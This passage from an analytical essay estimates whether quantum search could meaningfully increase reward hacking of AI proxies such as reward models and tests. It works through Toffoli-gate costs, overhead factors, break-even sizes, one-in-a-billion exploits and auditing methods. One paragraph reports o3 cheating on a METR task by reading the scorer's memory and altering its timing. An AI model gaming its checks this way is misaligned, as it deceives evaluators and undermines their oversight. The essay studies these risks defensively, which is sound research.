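*Coherent Rollout Oracles for Finite-Horizon Sequential Decision Problems* (Shukla, 2026) presents a reversible simulator for a planner that compares k possible first moves by simulating what follows each one. To find a move whose value is within ε of the best, classical simulation needs about k/ε² runs, while the quantum method needs about √k/ε. This quadratic speedup disappears if the simulator draws fresh randomness on each call, so every random number must be stored in qubits, and longer simulations need more of them. In the paper's epidemic model, each site on a grid needs two qubits to store its state and three for an eight-sided die in every round. By the paper's formula, a 10-by-10 grid simulated for ten rounds takes about 5,300 error-corrected qubits,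 plus some working space.

| Proxy | Coherent queries? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neural reward model | Possible in principle | It is fixed arithmetic with known weights |
| AI judge that samples its verdicts | Possible in principle | The quantum computer can store the random seed |
| Self-contained software tests | Possible in principle | The developer has the code and can limit the number of steps |
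| Simulated environment | Possible in principle | The developer has the code and can store the dice rolls |
| Human ratings | Impossible | The rater reads and remembers one particular output |
| Live website, customer or robot | Impossible | The surroundings record what the system did |

Records rule out the last two because a record acts like a measurement. *Framework for learning agents in quantum environments* (2015) describes an environment that answers every ordinary question correctly but answers a superposition of questions with a random mixture of ordinary answers, so quantum algorithms have no advantage there. According to *Advances in Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (2018), turning an environment into a usable oracle requires access to its memory and the ability to reverse it. A customer service bot's environment includes the customer, so the developer would have to restore the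 customer's memory to its state before the conversation.

A developer could instead train a reward model on human ratings or write a simulator of the website. The quantum computer would then optimize an approximation of the original proxy, and the approximation's errors would add to the proxy's own.

On an ordinary computer, a software test ends when the program finishes, but a circuit that tests a superposition of programs has to run for the longest time that any of them is allowed. The circuit also contains only the software that the developer has converted into circuit form. When o3 cheated on METR's task by reading the scorer's memory and tampering with its timing, it used the software around the test. A coherent search would not find that exploit unless the developer had built that software into the circuit too.

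Converting a proxy into a quantum circuit can also introduce new flaws. *QEncodeBench* (2026), a test of whether language models can write these circuits, warns that a wrong phase on a single input is enough to disturb the interference that Grover's algorithm relies on. If the error marks a bad output as a good one, the search can return that output as easily as a real solution, and the error would become another exploit.

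### The price of one query

Physical qubits make too many errors for long calculations, so engineers encode each "logical" qubit in many physical ones and check them repeatedly. With this encoding, some logical operations are fairly easy to perform, but others remain hard, including the Toffoli gate, which flips one bit only when two others are both 1. Arithmetic needs Toffoli gates or something equivalent. Each Toffoli gate uses up a specially prepared "magic state", and a quantum computer may devote much of its hardware to producing these states. Engineers therefore estimate the size of a calculation by counting its hard logical operations, mainly Toffoli gates and the simpler T gates.

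A reward model with a billion parameters performs about 10¹² arithmetic operations to read an answer of 500 tokens (words or parts of words), because it does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter and token. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) estimates that multiplying two 16-bit floating-point numbers takes about 200 Toffoli gates, counting only the 10-bit fractional parts and treating additions as free. Since half the operations are additions, the average is 100 Toffoli gates per operation, and one run of the reward model takes about 10¹⁴.

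Several of these assumptions could be wrong by a small factor. By the same formula, 4-bit numbers would reduce a multiplication to 32 Toffoli gates. Multiplying by the model's weights should also take fewer gates, because the weights are known in advance. But running the model backward to clear its intermediate results doubles the total. If a language model of the same size writes the answers, it also has to run forward and backward, so one iteration of amplitude amplification takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ hard operations.

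No planned machine comes close to this. *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing* (Bennink, Blume-Kohout and colleagues, 2026), a plan for the US Department of Energy, reports that the best current machines can perform about 5,000 operations on about 100 physical qubits. The table compares the paper's expectations, which it calls moderately optimistic, with what a single run of the reward model would require.

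| Machine | Hard logical operations before errors build up | Share of one run it could complete |
|---|---|---|
| First scientific machines, 2028 | 10⁴ to 10⁵ | At most a billionth |
| Industry projection for 2029 | 10⁵ to 10⁷ | At most a ten-millionth |
| Department's production-scale target | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | At most 0.01% |
| Industry projection for 2031–33 | 10⁹ to 10¹² | At most 1% |

Memory is also a problem. The weights need no qubits because engineers can build them into the circuit, but the values calculated from the answer must be stored in qubits. If the model represents each token by 2,000 16-bit numbers, a single layer's values for 500 tokens take up 16 million qubits. The blueprint's production machines would have only 1,000 to 10,000 logical qubits.

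Bennink and colleagues expect logical clocks to run below 100,000 cycles a second. At 100,000 cycles a second and one hard operation per cycle, a future machine with enough qubits and few enough errors would take 32 years to run the reward model once. Finding one marked output among a million would take it 785 iterations, or about 100,000 years. One Nvidia H100 chip working at its peak rate could write and score all million outputs in about 17 minutes.

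Software tests don't necessarily take less computation. A one-second test on a 3 GHz processor takes 3 billion steps. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020) note in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* that many operations that take a single clock cycle on a classical processor would need thousands of Toffoli gates on a quantum computer. At 1,000 gates per step, the test would take 3 × 10¹² Toffoli gates, not counting those needed to look up memory in superposition.

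### The overhead factor and the break-even size

The search size at which a quantum computer becomes worth using depends on the overhead factor, c. One quantum query takes c times as much time, money or energy as one classical query, depending on which is being compared. If a classical query takes 1 unit, searching N possibilities takes N units classically and c√N units with a quadratic speedup. The two are equal when √N = c, so the break-even size is c².

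With a quartic speedup, the quantum search takes time cN^(1/4). Setting this equal to N gives N^(3/4) = c, so the break-even size is c^(4/3). For a speedup of degree d, Babbush and colleagues give the break-even size as c^(d/(d−1)).

| Speedup | Break-even size | If c = 10¹³ | Quantum queries at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | c² | 10²⁶ | 10¹³ |
| Cubic | c^(3/2) | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3 million |
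| Quartic | c^(4/3) | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 21,500 |

These sizes are optimistic because they assume exactly √N runs of the proxy. Finding the highest-scoring output can take about 17√N runs, which would multiply the quadratic break-even size by nearly 300.

A search larger than the break-even size may still take too long to be useful. At 32 years per query, even the 21,500 queries in the quartic row would take almost 700,000 years.

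### Where the estimate of 10¹³ comes from

The value of c in the table comes from *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which compares how many operations a dollar buys on quantum and classical machines. Cloud providers charged $1.30 to $1.60 a second for a small superconducting quantum processor. The paper assumes a clock speed of 2 million cycles a second and a hundredfold slowdown for error correction, so a dollar buys roughly 10⁴ logical operations. It raises this to 10⁵ because a processor can act on several qubits at once. An H100 chip performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and rents for $2 to $4 an hour, so a dollar buys about 10¹⁸ operations. Dividing 10¹⁸ by 10⁵ gives a c of 10¹³, and the break-even size for Grover's algorithm is c², or 10²⁶.

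They applied the same model to two tasks in AI development. The first is hyperparameter search, in which a developer trains many versions of a network with different settings, such as the learning rate, and keeps the best. A quantum computer would outperform a classical one only in a search of about 10²⁴ experiments or more. The largest such search they knew of ran several hundred. The second task is choosing actions in reinforcement learning, where the threshold is more than 10²⁰ options. Both thresholds are below 10²⁶, probably because the model projects improvements in hardware.

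A quantum speedup for hyperparameter search helps only if trying N² settings at random gives a better result than trying N settings with a smarter classical method. The search must also use a sample of the training data small enough to load. Each query is an entire training run, which would usually take far longer than scoring one answer.

The assumption that most favors the quantum computer is that one quantum gate does as much work as one floating-point operation. *The Fast for the Curious* (McArdle, Dalzell and colleagues, 2025) points out that a logical quantum operation is closer to an elementary gate such as AND. If each arithmetic operation takes 100 hard quantum operations, c rises to 10¹⁵ and the break-even size to 10³⁰. Toffoli gates are also 10 to 100 times slower than the two-qubit gates whose speed Gundlach and colleagues used.

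The price of quantum hardware is the least certain input. One of the processors in the comparison has 27 physical qubits, while the designs cited in the Department of Energy's blueprint need 72 to 584 per logical qubit. The price of an error-corrected machine is therefore a guess, and could be much higher at first, then fall.

Gundlach and colleagues also tested how their forecasts for Grover's algorithm change with the inputs. Less favorable assumptions about the quantum computer delayed its advantage considerably, but more favorable ones barely brought it forward. The limit was running time, which they capped at a month per calculation. At 20,000 logical steps a second, a search of 10²⁶ items would take 16 years even if each query were a single gate, and having more qubits would do little to shorten it.

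Changing the type of qubit doesn't obviously solve this. They found that trapped-ion machines were about a thousand times slower and a thousand times more expensive than superconducting ones. Neutral-atom machines were roughly ten times slower but ten times cheaper. Photonic machines might be faster, but they lacked the data to judge.

### Earlier estimates

The argument that error correction cancels small speedups is older than current AI systems. In 2020, Babbush and colleagues called it "folk wisdom" among specialists and quantified it. One of those colleagues, Hartmut Neven, co-wrote the 2026 essay predicting that quantum computing and AI would merge.

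"Focus beyond Quadratic Speedups for Error-Corrected Quantum Advantage" estimates that one Toffoli gate takes 170 microseconds on a superconducting machine. In its most generous example, a query needs only 100 of these gates, or 17 milliseconds, while one classical processor core answers it in 33 nanoseconds. The ratio of these times, c, is about 500,000, so a quantum computer with a quadratic speedup would have to run for 2.4 hours to break even with that core. But classical searches are easy to divide among many cores. Against 3,000 cores, which an error-corrected quantum computer might need anyway to process its error checks, breaking even takes about a year.

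Their realistic example was simulated annealing on a problem with 512 variables, where a step takes 440 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 7 nanoseconds on a classical core. The quantum computer would need 320 days to break even with one core and 880,000 years to break even with a million. If the speedup were quartic, which nobody expects for this problem, it would break even with a million cores in 4.9 hours. Against a million cores, c is about 6 × 10¹³, close to the later estimate based on cloud prices.

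In 2023, Hoefler and colleagues estimated how complex a query could be if a quantum computer had to outperform a single classical chip within about two weeks. They assumed 10,000 logical qubits and gates that take 10 microseconds. With a quadratic speedup, the query could contain at most 68 elementary logical operations, or one fifth of a 16-bit multiplication. With a quartic speedup, it could contain 2.8 million multiplications. That would be enough for some scientific problems, but a billion-parameter reward model needs hundreds of thousands of times as many multiplications.

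### Bitcoin mining as a second case

Bitcoin mining is a good test of Grover's algorithm because the proxy takes little computation to evaluate, is precisely defined and has no known shortcut. Miners guess inputs to a scrambling function, double SHA-256, until one produces an output below a target. Dallaire-Demers (2026), in *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining*, calculated what a quantum miner would need.

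Calculating the function once takes 304,128 T gates. Each iteration of Grover's algorithm must also clear the intermediate values and compare the result with the target, which brings the total to about 612,000 T gates, so the first machines in the Department of Energy's plan could not complete one iteration. At Bitcoin's easiest setting, about one guess in 4.3 billion succeeds. Grover's algorithm would need 51,000 iterations to find a successful guess, occupying 1.6 million physical qubits for more than two hours. A modern mining chip makes 4.3 billion guesses using less than a tenth of a joule.

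Dallaire-Demers's estimates for superconducting machines imply about 67 watts of electricity per physical qubit. Measured in energy, c is then about 10¹⁸, and the break-even size is around 10³⁶ guesses. Finding a Bitcoin block in January 2025 took about 5 × 10²³ guesses. The 67-watt figure is very uncertain, and other researchers have proposed designs using as little as a thousandth of a watt per qubit. Even then, c would be about 10¹³ and the break-even size about 10²⁶, the same as in the estimate based on cloud prices.

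Real mining is harder still, because a new block appears about every ten minutes. Each quantum machine has time for only a few thousand iterations, so a miner has to divide the work among many machines, which loses most of the quadratic gain. Dallaire-Demers estimates that this would take about 10²⁵ watts, although scaling up the paper's figures for easier settings gives about 10²⁴. The whole Bitcoin network uses 10 to 15 billion watts, so even the lower figure is about 10¹⁴ times as much.

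### How far the overhead could fall

These estimates assume designs that engineers are already improving. McArdle and colleagues at Amazon describe several ways to make error-corrected machines faster. In the standard design, a logical gate takes about 25 rounds of error checking. "Transversal" gates act on matching pairs of physical qubits at once and need only a few rounds. Another scheme, active volume, uses long-range connections to run more operations at the same time, and has cut running times by a factor of 10 to 100 in studies of code-breaking and chemistry. In a third approach, the machine prepares gates in advance, so its speed depends mainly on how fast it can measure qubits and process the results. Logical clocks could then approach a million cycles a second, but this often requires many more qubits.

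Algorithms are improving too. In 2019 researchers estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit number, the size used in common encryption, would take 20 million physical qubits. A later design needs fewer than a million but takes longer to run. Bennink and colleagues say better algorithms have cut resource estimates by several orders of magnitude in ten years, but they doubt further work will cut the estimates for the most-studied problems by more than a factor of 10 to 100. Reversible reward models have been studied much less than factoring, so they may have more room for improvement.

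The table shows what would be enough, starting from c = 10¹³.

| Size of search | Largest useful c, quadratic speedup | Reduction needed | Largest useful c, quartic speedup | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 1,000 | 10 billion times | 32,000 | 300 million times |
| One billion | 32,000 | 300 million times | 5.6 million | 1.8 million times |
| One trillion | 1 million | 10 million times | 1 billion | 10,000 times |

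Suppose transversal gates reduced c by a factor of 25, active volume by 100 and better algorithms by 100. These reductions probably overlap, but if they multiplied in full, c would fall to 4 × 10⁷. The break-even size would then be about 10¹⁵ with a quadratic speedup and 14 billion with a quartic one. Premise 3 could hold for a problem with a quartic speedup and a simple query, but it would still fail for an ordinary search against a reward model, for which nobody has shown more than a quadratic speedup.

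A smaller proxy would make little difference. A reward model with a million parameters needs about 10¹¹ hard operations per run, which would be feasible under the most optimistic projection for 2031–33. But a classical computer would also run it a thousand times faster than the larger proxy, so c would stay about the same. A smaller proxy might also be easier to game, since smaller reward models withstood less optimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

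Cheaper quantum hardware can't close the gap by itself, because error correction needs a lot of classical computing. Bennink and colleagues put this at up to 50 petaflops, or 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. A classical computer of that power could score 50,000 answers a second with the billion-parameter reward model, or about 5 × 10¹³ in the 32 years that one coherent run takes. Even if the quantum hardware were free, c would therefore be around 5 × 10¹³ at 100,000 hard operations a second. Lowering c to 1,000 without more classical support would require 5 × 10¹⁵ hard operations a second.

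Exponential speedups are much less sensitive to c. McArdle and colleagues estimate that breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, the kind that protects many digital signatures, takes about 40 million hard operations and 17 minutes on a machine with 1.9 million physical qubits. A machine of that size is within the range projected for the early 2030s, and breaking the key takes less than a millionth of the work in one run of the reward model. A grader that relies on such signatures could therefore become easy to fool long before a quantum computer can run the reward model on a single essay.

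## How much gaming a quantum speedup would add

Premise 4 is that the speedup adds a lot compared with the progress of classical computing. Testing this requires converting speedups into optimization pressure, and there seem to be no published estimates of this kind. The figures below for added pressure, lost reward, exploit risk and equivalent years of growth are therefore original calculations. They combine Gao and colleagues' fitted best-of-n curve with the overhead factor of a quantum query, c.

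### A quantum computer with no overhead

Suppose first that a quantum query uses no more resources than a classical one. Then n queries achieve about as much as n² classical samples, and a KL divergence of K nats becomes about 2K + 1. The curve depends on d, the square root of the divergence. An optimizer that moves from the peak of the curve to x times the peak's d loses a share (x − 1)² of its gain in true reward. If the divergence exactly doubled, x would be √2 and the loss would be about 17%.

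The extra nat makes the loss larger for searches of ordinary size:

| Samples at the peak | Samples after squaring | KL divergence, in nats | Rise in d | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1.4 to 3.6 | 61% | 37% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 3.6 to 8.2 | 51% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 5.9 to 12.8 | 47% | 22% |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 8.2 to 17.4 | 46% | 21% |
| Very large | Its square | Doubles | 41% | 17% |

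Gao and colleagues checked a range that ended at about 10 nats. Only the 10 and 100 rows stay within that range, because squaring any number above 245 goes past it. The rows below those are extrapolations and could be too optimistic.

The effect of a speedup depends more on the developer's starting point than on the size of the search. A developer halfway to the peak has 75% of the largest possible gain in true reward, and a speedup that multiplies d by √2 raises that to 91%. A developer at one and a half times the peak distance also has 75%, but the same speedup would leave the true reward below that of the original model. Both would see equally good results before the speedup, so they could tell which side of the peak they were on only by checking the true reward at more than one level of optimization.

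Reinforcement learning could be more sensitive to a speedup. Without a KL penalty, the divergence in the 2022 experiments grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew in proportion to the steps. On the reinforcement-learning curve, the whole gain disappears when d reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak. Tripling the number of training steps could therefore do more damage than squaring the number of samples. No known quantum algorithm offers such a speedup for gradient descent in general, but an ordinary increase in computing power could provide the extra steps.

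Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback would help. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a training run into k equal stretches, and retraining between them, adds βd log k to the final true reward. Dividing the run in two would more than offset a 41% increase in d. The calculation assumes that the curve's constants stay the same after each retraining, an assumption they did not test.

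In *Do Quantum AIs Dream in Paths?*, Cai, Deng and Chen (2026) simulated a small search of this kind. Their models solved a sliding puzzle by choosing up to eight moves, each from three options, and an exact checker accepted any path that reached the target. Four rounds of amplitude amplification use the path-generating circuit nine times and can make finding a rare path up to 81 times as likely as with one classical sample, while nine classical samples make it up to nine times as likely.

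With the same number of circuit uses, the trained quantum models were 3.2 to 3.9 times as accurate on unseen puzzles as the best classical ones. An untrained model that spread its choices evenly did even better with the same amplification, so training had hurt performance on new puzzles. The comparison also doesn't account for the resources each circuit use takes.

### What overhead does to the gain

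If one quantum query takes the same resources as c classical samples, a developer who could draw n classical samples could instead make n/c quantum queries, which are equivalent to (n/c)² samples. Quantum search therefore multiplies the effective number of samples by n/c² and changes the optimization pressure by about ln(n/c²) nats. When n is below the break-even size of c², this change is negative, so quantum search applies less optimization pressure than classical sampling.

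The table shows this change for three values of c. The value 10¹³ comes from *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*. Engineers would have to cut that overhead ten-million-fold to reach 10⁶ and ten-billion-fold to reach 10³.

| Budget, in classical samples | c = 10¹³ | c = 10⁶ | c = 10³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | Less than one query | Less than one query | −4.6 nats |
| 10⁸ | Less than one query | −9.2 nats | +4.6 nats |
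| 10¹² | Less than one query | 0 | +13.8 nats |
| 10¹⁶ | −23.0 nats | +9.2 nats | +23.0 nats |
| Break-even size | 10²⁶ | 10¹² | 10⁶ |

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known AI data center has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Running billion-parameter models at peak speed, it could write and score 10¹² answers in about 11 minutes or 10¹⁶ in 77 days, but 10²⁶ would take about 2 billion years. At today's estimated overhead, a quantum computer would therefore weaken any search that a developer could actually run.

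With c = 10³ and a budget of 10⁸ samples, the developer can make 100,000 quantum queries, which are equivalent to 10¹⁰ samples. This is 100 times the original budget, an increase of 4.6 nats. The divergence rises from 17.4 to 22.0 nats, and d rises by about 12%. A developer who was exactly at the peak would lose about 1.5% of the gain, because the curve is nearly flat there.

In a badly overoptimized search, classical sampling alone would cause most of the damage. If the peak were at 1,000 samples, a classical search with 10⁸ samples would lose 51% of the largest possible gain, and the quantum search would lose 87%. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the fitted range, but they illustrate how slowly the pressure from best-of-n grows.

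The developer could also get the same increase by renting more H100 time. At the rental prices and peak speeds used to estimate c, writing and scoring 10⁸ answers on H100 chips costs roughly $60 to $110, and 10¹⁰ answers cost $6,000 to $11,000. Even after a ten-billion-fold improvement, the quantum computer would save this developer at most about $11,000.

The 100-fold figure is generous because it assumes that covering N possibilities takes exactly √N runs of the proxy. Finding a single marked output takes 1.57√N runs, which reduces the gain to about 40-fold. Finding the highest-scoring output takes up to about 17√N runs. At that upper bound, 100,000 runs would cover about 35 million outputs, fewer than the 100 million that the classical search covers.

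The largest gains in the table would also take a long time. An H100 writes and scores an answer in about a millisecond, so a quantum computer with c = 10³ that rented for the same hourly price would take about a second per query. A budget of 10¹² samples would cover a billion queries, which would take a single machine 32 years. Spreading the queries over many machines loses part of the speedup, and if each machine makes T queries, the gain is T/c however many machines there are. A developer willing to wait a month could therefore gain at most about 2,600-fold, or 7.9 nats, whatever the budget.

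Some search spaces are far larger than 10²⁶, but Grover's algorithm would take too long to search them at one evaluation per second. For example, *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* suggests that Grover-type methods might one day search for the weights of binary neural networks, in which each weight has two possible values. Just 100 such weights have about 10³⁰ settings. Grover's algorithm would need almost 10¹⁵ evaluations to find the best one, which would take 28 million years at that rate.

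### Comparison with classical growth

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Li at the research group Epoch AI, compares two measures of the world's supply of AI chips. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which can limit how fast a model produces text.

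Capacity growing 4.6-fold a year takes about three years to increase 100-fold. A month-long quantum search at c = 10³ would give a 2,600-fold gain, equal to about five years of that growth. If developers used all the new capacity to draw more samples, ordinary growth would add about 1.5 nats of pressure every year.

These totals are worldwide, however, and part of the growth comes from buying more chips. The overhead factor compares costs, so the price per sample is a fairer comparison for a developer with a fixed budget. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a 100-fold gain takes more than 11 years.

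Better software shortens the wait by reducing the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that this requirement falls about sixfold a year. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale and used three families of Llama models to measure how capability rises with compute. They then calculated how much less compute newer models needed for the same score. The estimate is very uncertain. One Llama family implied a fourfold yearly gain and another a twentyfold gain, and the full range ran from no gain to fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold from an earlier study.

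Training efficiency also differs from the price of sampling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate more relevant to best-of-n. For open models with a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, better algorithms alone cut the price of running a model by a factor of 3.22 a year (90% confidence interval 1.54 to 6.75). Total prices for a fixed capability fell much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the test, because they also reflect cheaper hardware, changes in pricing and heavier training of small models.

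| What grows | Yearly factor | Years to match a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | 11.5 |
| World computing capacity for AI | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Cheaper inference from algorithms alone | 3.22 | 3.9 |
| World capacity to run AI agents | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Training efficiency | 6 | 2.6 |
| Cheaper inference from all causes | 9 to 900 | 2.1 to 0.7 |

Multiplying the hardware figure of 1.49 by the algorithmic figure of 3.22 gives 4.8, close to the growth in agent capacity. Three years is therefore a reasonable estimate for a developer with a fixed budget as well, although the two figures cover different periods and multiplying them may not be accurate.

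Quantum computers would benefit from some of this progress too. If a better algorithm halves the number of operations in a reward model, the same budget pays for twice as many classical samples and twice as many quantum queries. Doubling the quantum queries is equivalent to quadrupling the classical samples. Cheaper classical chips make quantum search less competitive by raising c, unless quantum hardware becomes cheaper as well. If a developer's budget of 10⁸ samples grew 4.6-fold a year, quantum search would break even in six years with c fixed at 10⁶, or in 27 years with c fixed at 10¹³.

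Sevilla and Moreno's idea of a compute overhang suggests another concern, that a sudden 100-fold jump would give developers less time to fix their proxies than the same increase spread over three years. This concern is sound, but it applies only if the overhead c falls suddenly from far above break-even to far below it. The gain is proportional to 1/c², so each tenfold fall in c multiplies the effective number of samples by 100. Developers could watch published estimates of c for signs of such a fall.

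### A one-in-a-billion exploit

The strongest argument that a modest speedup matters is that average curves can hide a rare and severe exploit. Suppose a model produces such an exploit once in a billion samples, and it always receives the highest proxy score, so best-of-n selects it whenever it appears. A search with 10⁸ samples then selects it about 10% of the time, while a search equivalent to 10¹⁰ samples selects it almost every time.

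| Probability of the exploit per sample | Selected with 10⁸ samples | Selected with the equivalent of 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 9.5% | Over 99.99% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0% | 63% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The same 100-fold gain that removes 1.5% of the benefit at the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve could thus make a disaster ten times as likely. The gain makes little difference for exploits more common than about 10⁻⁷, which the classical search already finds, or for those much rarer than 10⁻¹², which neither search is likely to find. The added danger therefore depends on how many severe exploits fall between those limits, which nobody has measured for a real proxy.

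Beirami and colleagues show how such an exploit could go unnoticed. In examples with hand-picked probabilities, the true KL divergence leveled off as n grew and rose again only when the search reached the next rare, high-scoring output. The rise came at about 10,000 samples in one example, and at about 1,000 and again at about 100,000 in another. A developer who saw the divergence level off might wrongly conclude that more search would change nothing.

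Stopping at a measured hacking threshold doesn't solve the problem either. The method of Khalaf and colleagues relies on a sample of true scores, and a sample of 60,000 responses, the number in one of their experiments, would have only a 0.006% chance of containing a one-in-a-billion exploit. If the sample missed the exploit, the threshold would account only for the more common errors.

Real models do have rare bad outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the increase may be false alarms, because an AI judge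 decided which answers were harmful and had 10,000 chances per request to make a mistake. The experiment measured harmful answers rather than reward exploits, and it could not detect anything as rare as one in a billion.

In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, going from 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ samples raises the largest error from about 10,000 to about 100,000. With Gaussian errors, it would rise by only about 13%. If the heavy-tailed errors are unrelated to quality, the search is still only wasted, but if each unit of error also does some harm, the result becomes ten times as harmful.

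A classical developer would reach the same exploits with 100 times the compute, or in about three years if compute grows 4.6-fold a year. The rare-exploit case is therefore good evidence that a 100-fold gain from any source can matter, but weaker evidence that quantum computers pose a special danger.

### Auditing with quantum search

An auditor could use the same speedup to look for exploits before a system is deployed. The simplest audit is to run the developer's own search and have a person read the winning output after measurement, so nobody has to rate a superposition. If the search would nearly always select a one-in-a-billion exploit, the audit would nearly always find it too.

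An audit for gaming needs to test the model with amplification. In Cai and colleagues' method, four rounds of amplification work best when the model's raw success rate is about 3%, which they raise to nearly 100%. If the checker rewarded an exploit that appeared in 3% of the raw outputs, the exploit could appear in almost all of the final ones. An auditor who sampled the model without amplification would measure a gaming rate of only 3%.

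Searching for exploits is harder than searching for high scores, which requires only the proxy. To recognize an exploit, an auditor's quantum circuit needs something closer to the true objective. The circuit could mark outputs that the proxy scores highly and a larger, better reward model scores poorly. This would miss any flaw that both models share, and Gao and colleagues warn that errors in different reward models may be strongly correlated.

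Quantum computers can also help estimate how often an exploit occurs. A method called amplitude estimation measures the probability of a marked result rather than finding an example. To measure a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within 10%, an auditor would need about 10¹¹ ordinary samples or, ignoring constant factors, about 300,000 quantum queries. The quantum estimate would use roughly 300 times fewer resources than ordinary sampling if c = 10³, but about three times more if c = 10⁶.

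Auditors already have classical methods that need fewer samples than plain sampling. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws outputs from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and then corrects for the change. They make the unsafe version by comparing the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then adding the average difference to its activity as it runs. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the unsafe version gives it once in five. The auditor then counts each appearance in the unsafe version's outputs as 1/2,000 of a sighting. In 500 samples the answer appears about 100 times, which counts as 0.05 sightings and gives the correct estimate of one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the auditor would have about a 5% chance of seeing the answer even once.

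In tests, this method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It works best when the auditor has examples of the bad behavior, so it may do little to reveal an exploit that nobody has thought of. The plain-sampling checks used 10,000 samples per request, so they provide little evidence of how well the method works for behavior that occurs once in a billion samples.

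*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead extrapolates from the most dangerous queries in a small test to forecast the risk when a deployed model receives far more queries. The forecasts depend on the test queries resembling the later ones and on the extreme values following a regular pattern. An exploit unlike anything in the test could break that pattern, as the rare outputs did in Beirami and colleagues' examples.

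Formal verification is meant to rule out a whole class of failures without sampling. *Predominant Aspects on Security for Quantum Machine Learning* (2024) describes early work by Franco and colleagues on using quantum computers to check whether small changes to an input could alter a classical neural network's answer. They treat this as an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A similar check might show that no small edit to an essay could raise its reward by more than a set amount. It would not cover exploits that look nothing like the original essay, and optimization problems of this type are generally hard for quantum computers too.

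Whether the speedup favors optimizers or auditors depends partly on how many exploits there are, because an optimizer needs to find only one while a thorough auditor tries to find them all. Suppose there are 100 equally likely exploits. Finding all of them takes about 519 times as many samples as finding the first with classical sampling, but about 186 times as many queries with quantum search, because the quantum speedup is largest when only a few exploits are left to find. Quantum search would therefore narrow the optimizer's advantage if both sides had the same resources.

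Unequal budgets have the opposite effect. An auditor with 1% of the developer's budget can draw 1% as many classical samples or make 1% as many quantum queries, but those queries are equivalent to only 0.01% as many samples as the developer's queries. With c = 10³ and a developer's budget of 10⁸ classical samples, the developer's quantum search is equivalent to 10¹⁰ samples and the auditor's to 10⁶. The developer's search would almost certainly select a one-in-a-billion exploit, and the auditor would have a 0.1% chance of finding it first. An auditor with little money would do better to spend it on one run of the developer's search at full size than on many smaller runs.
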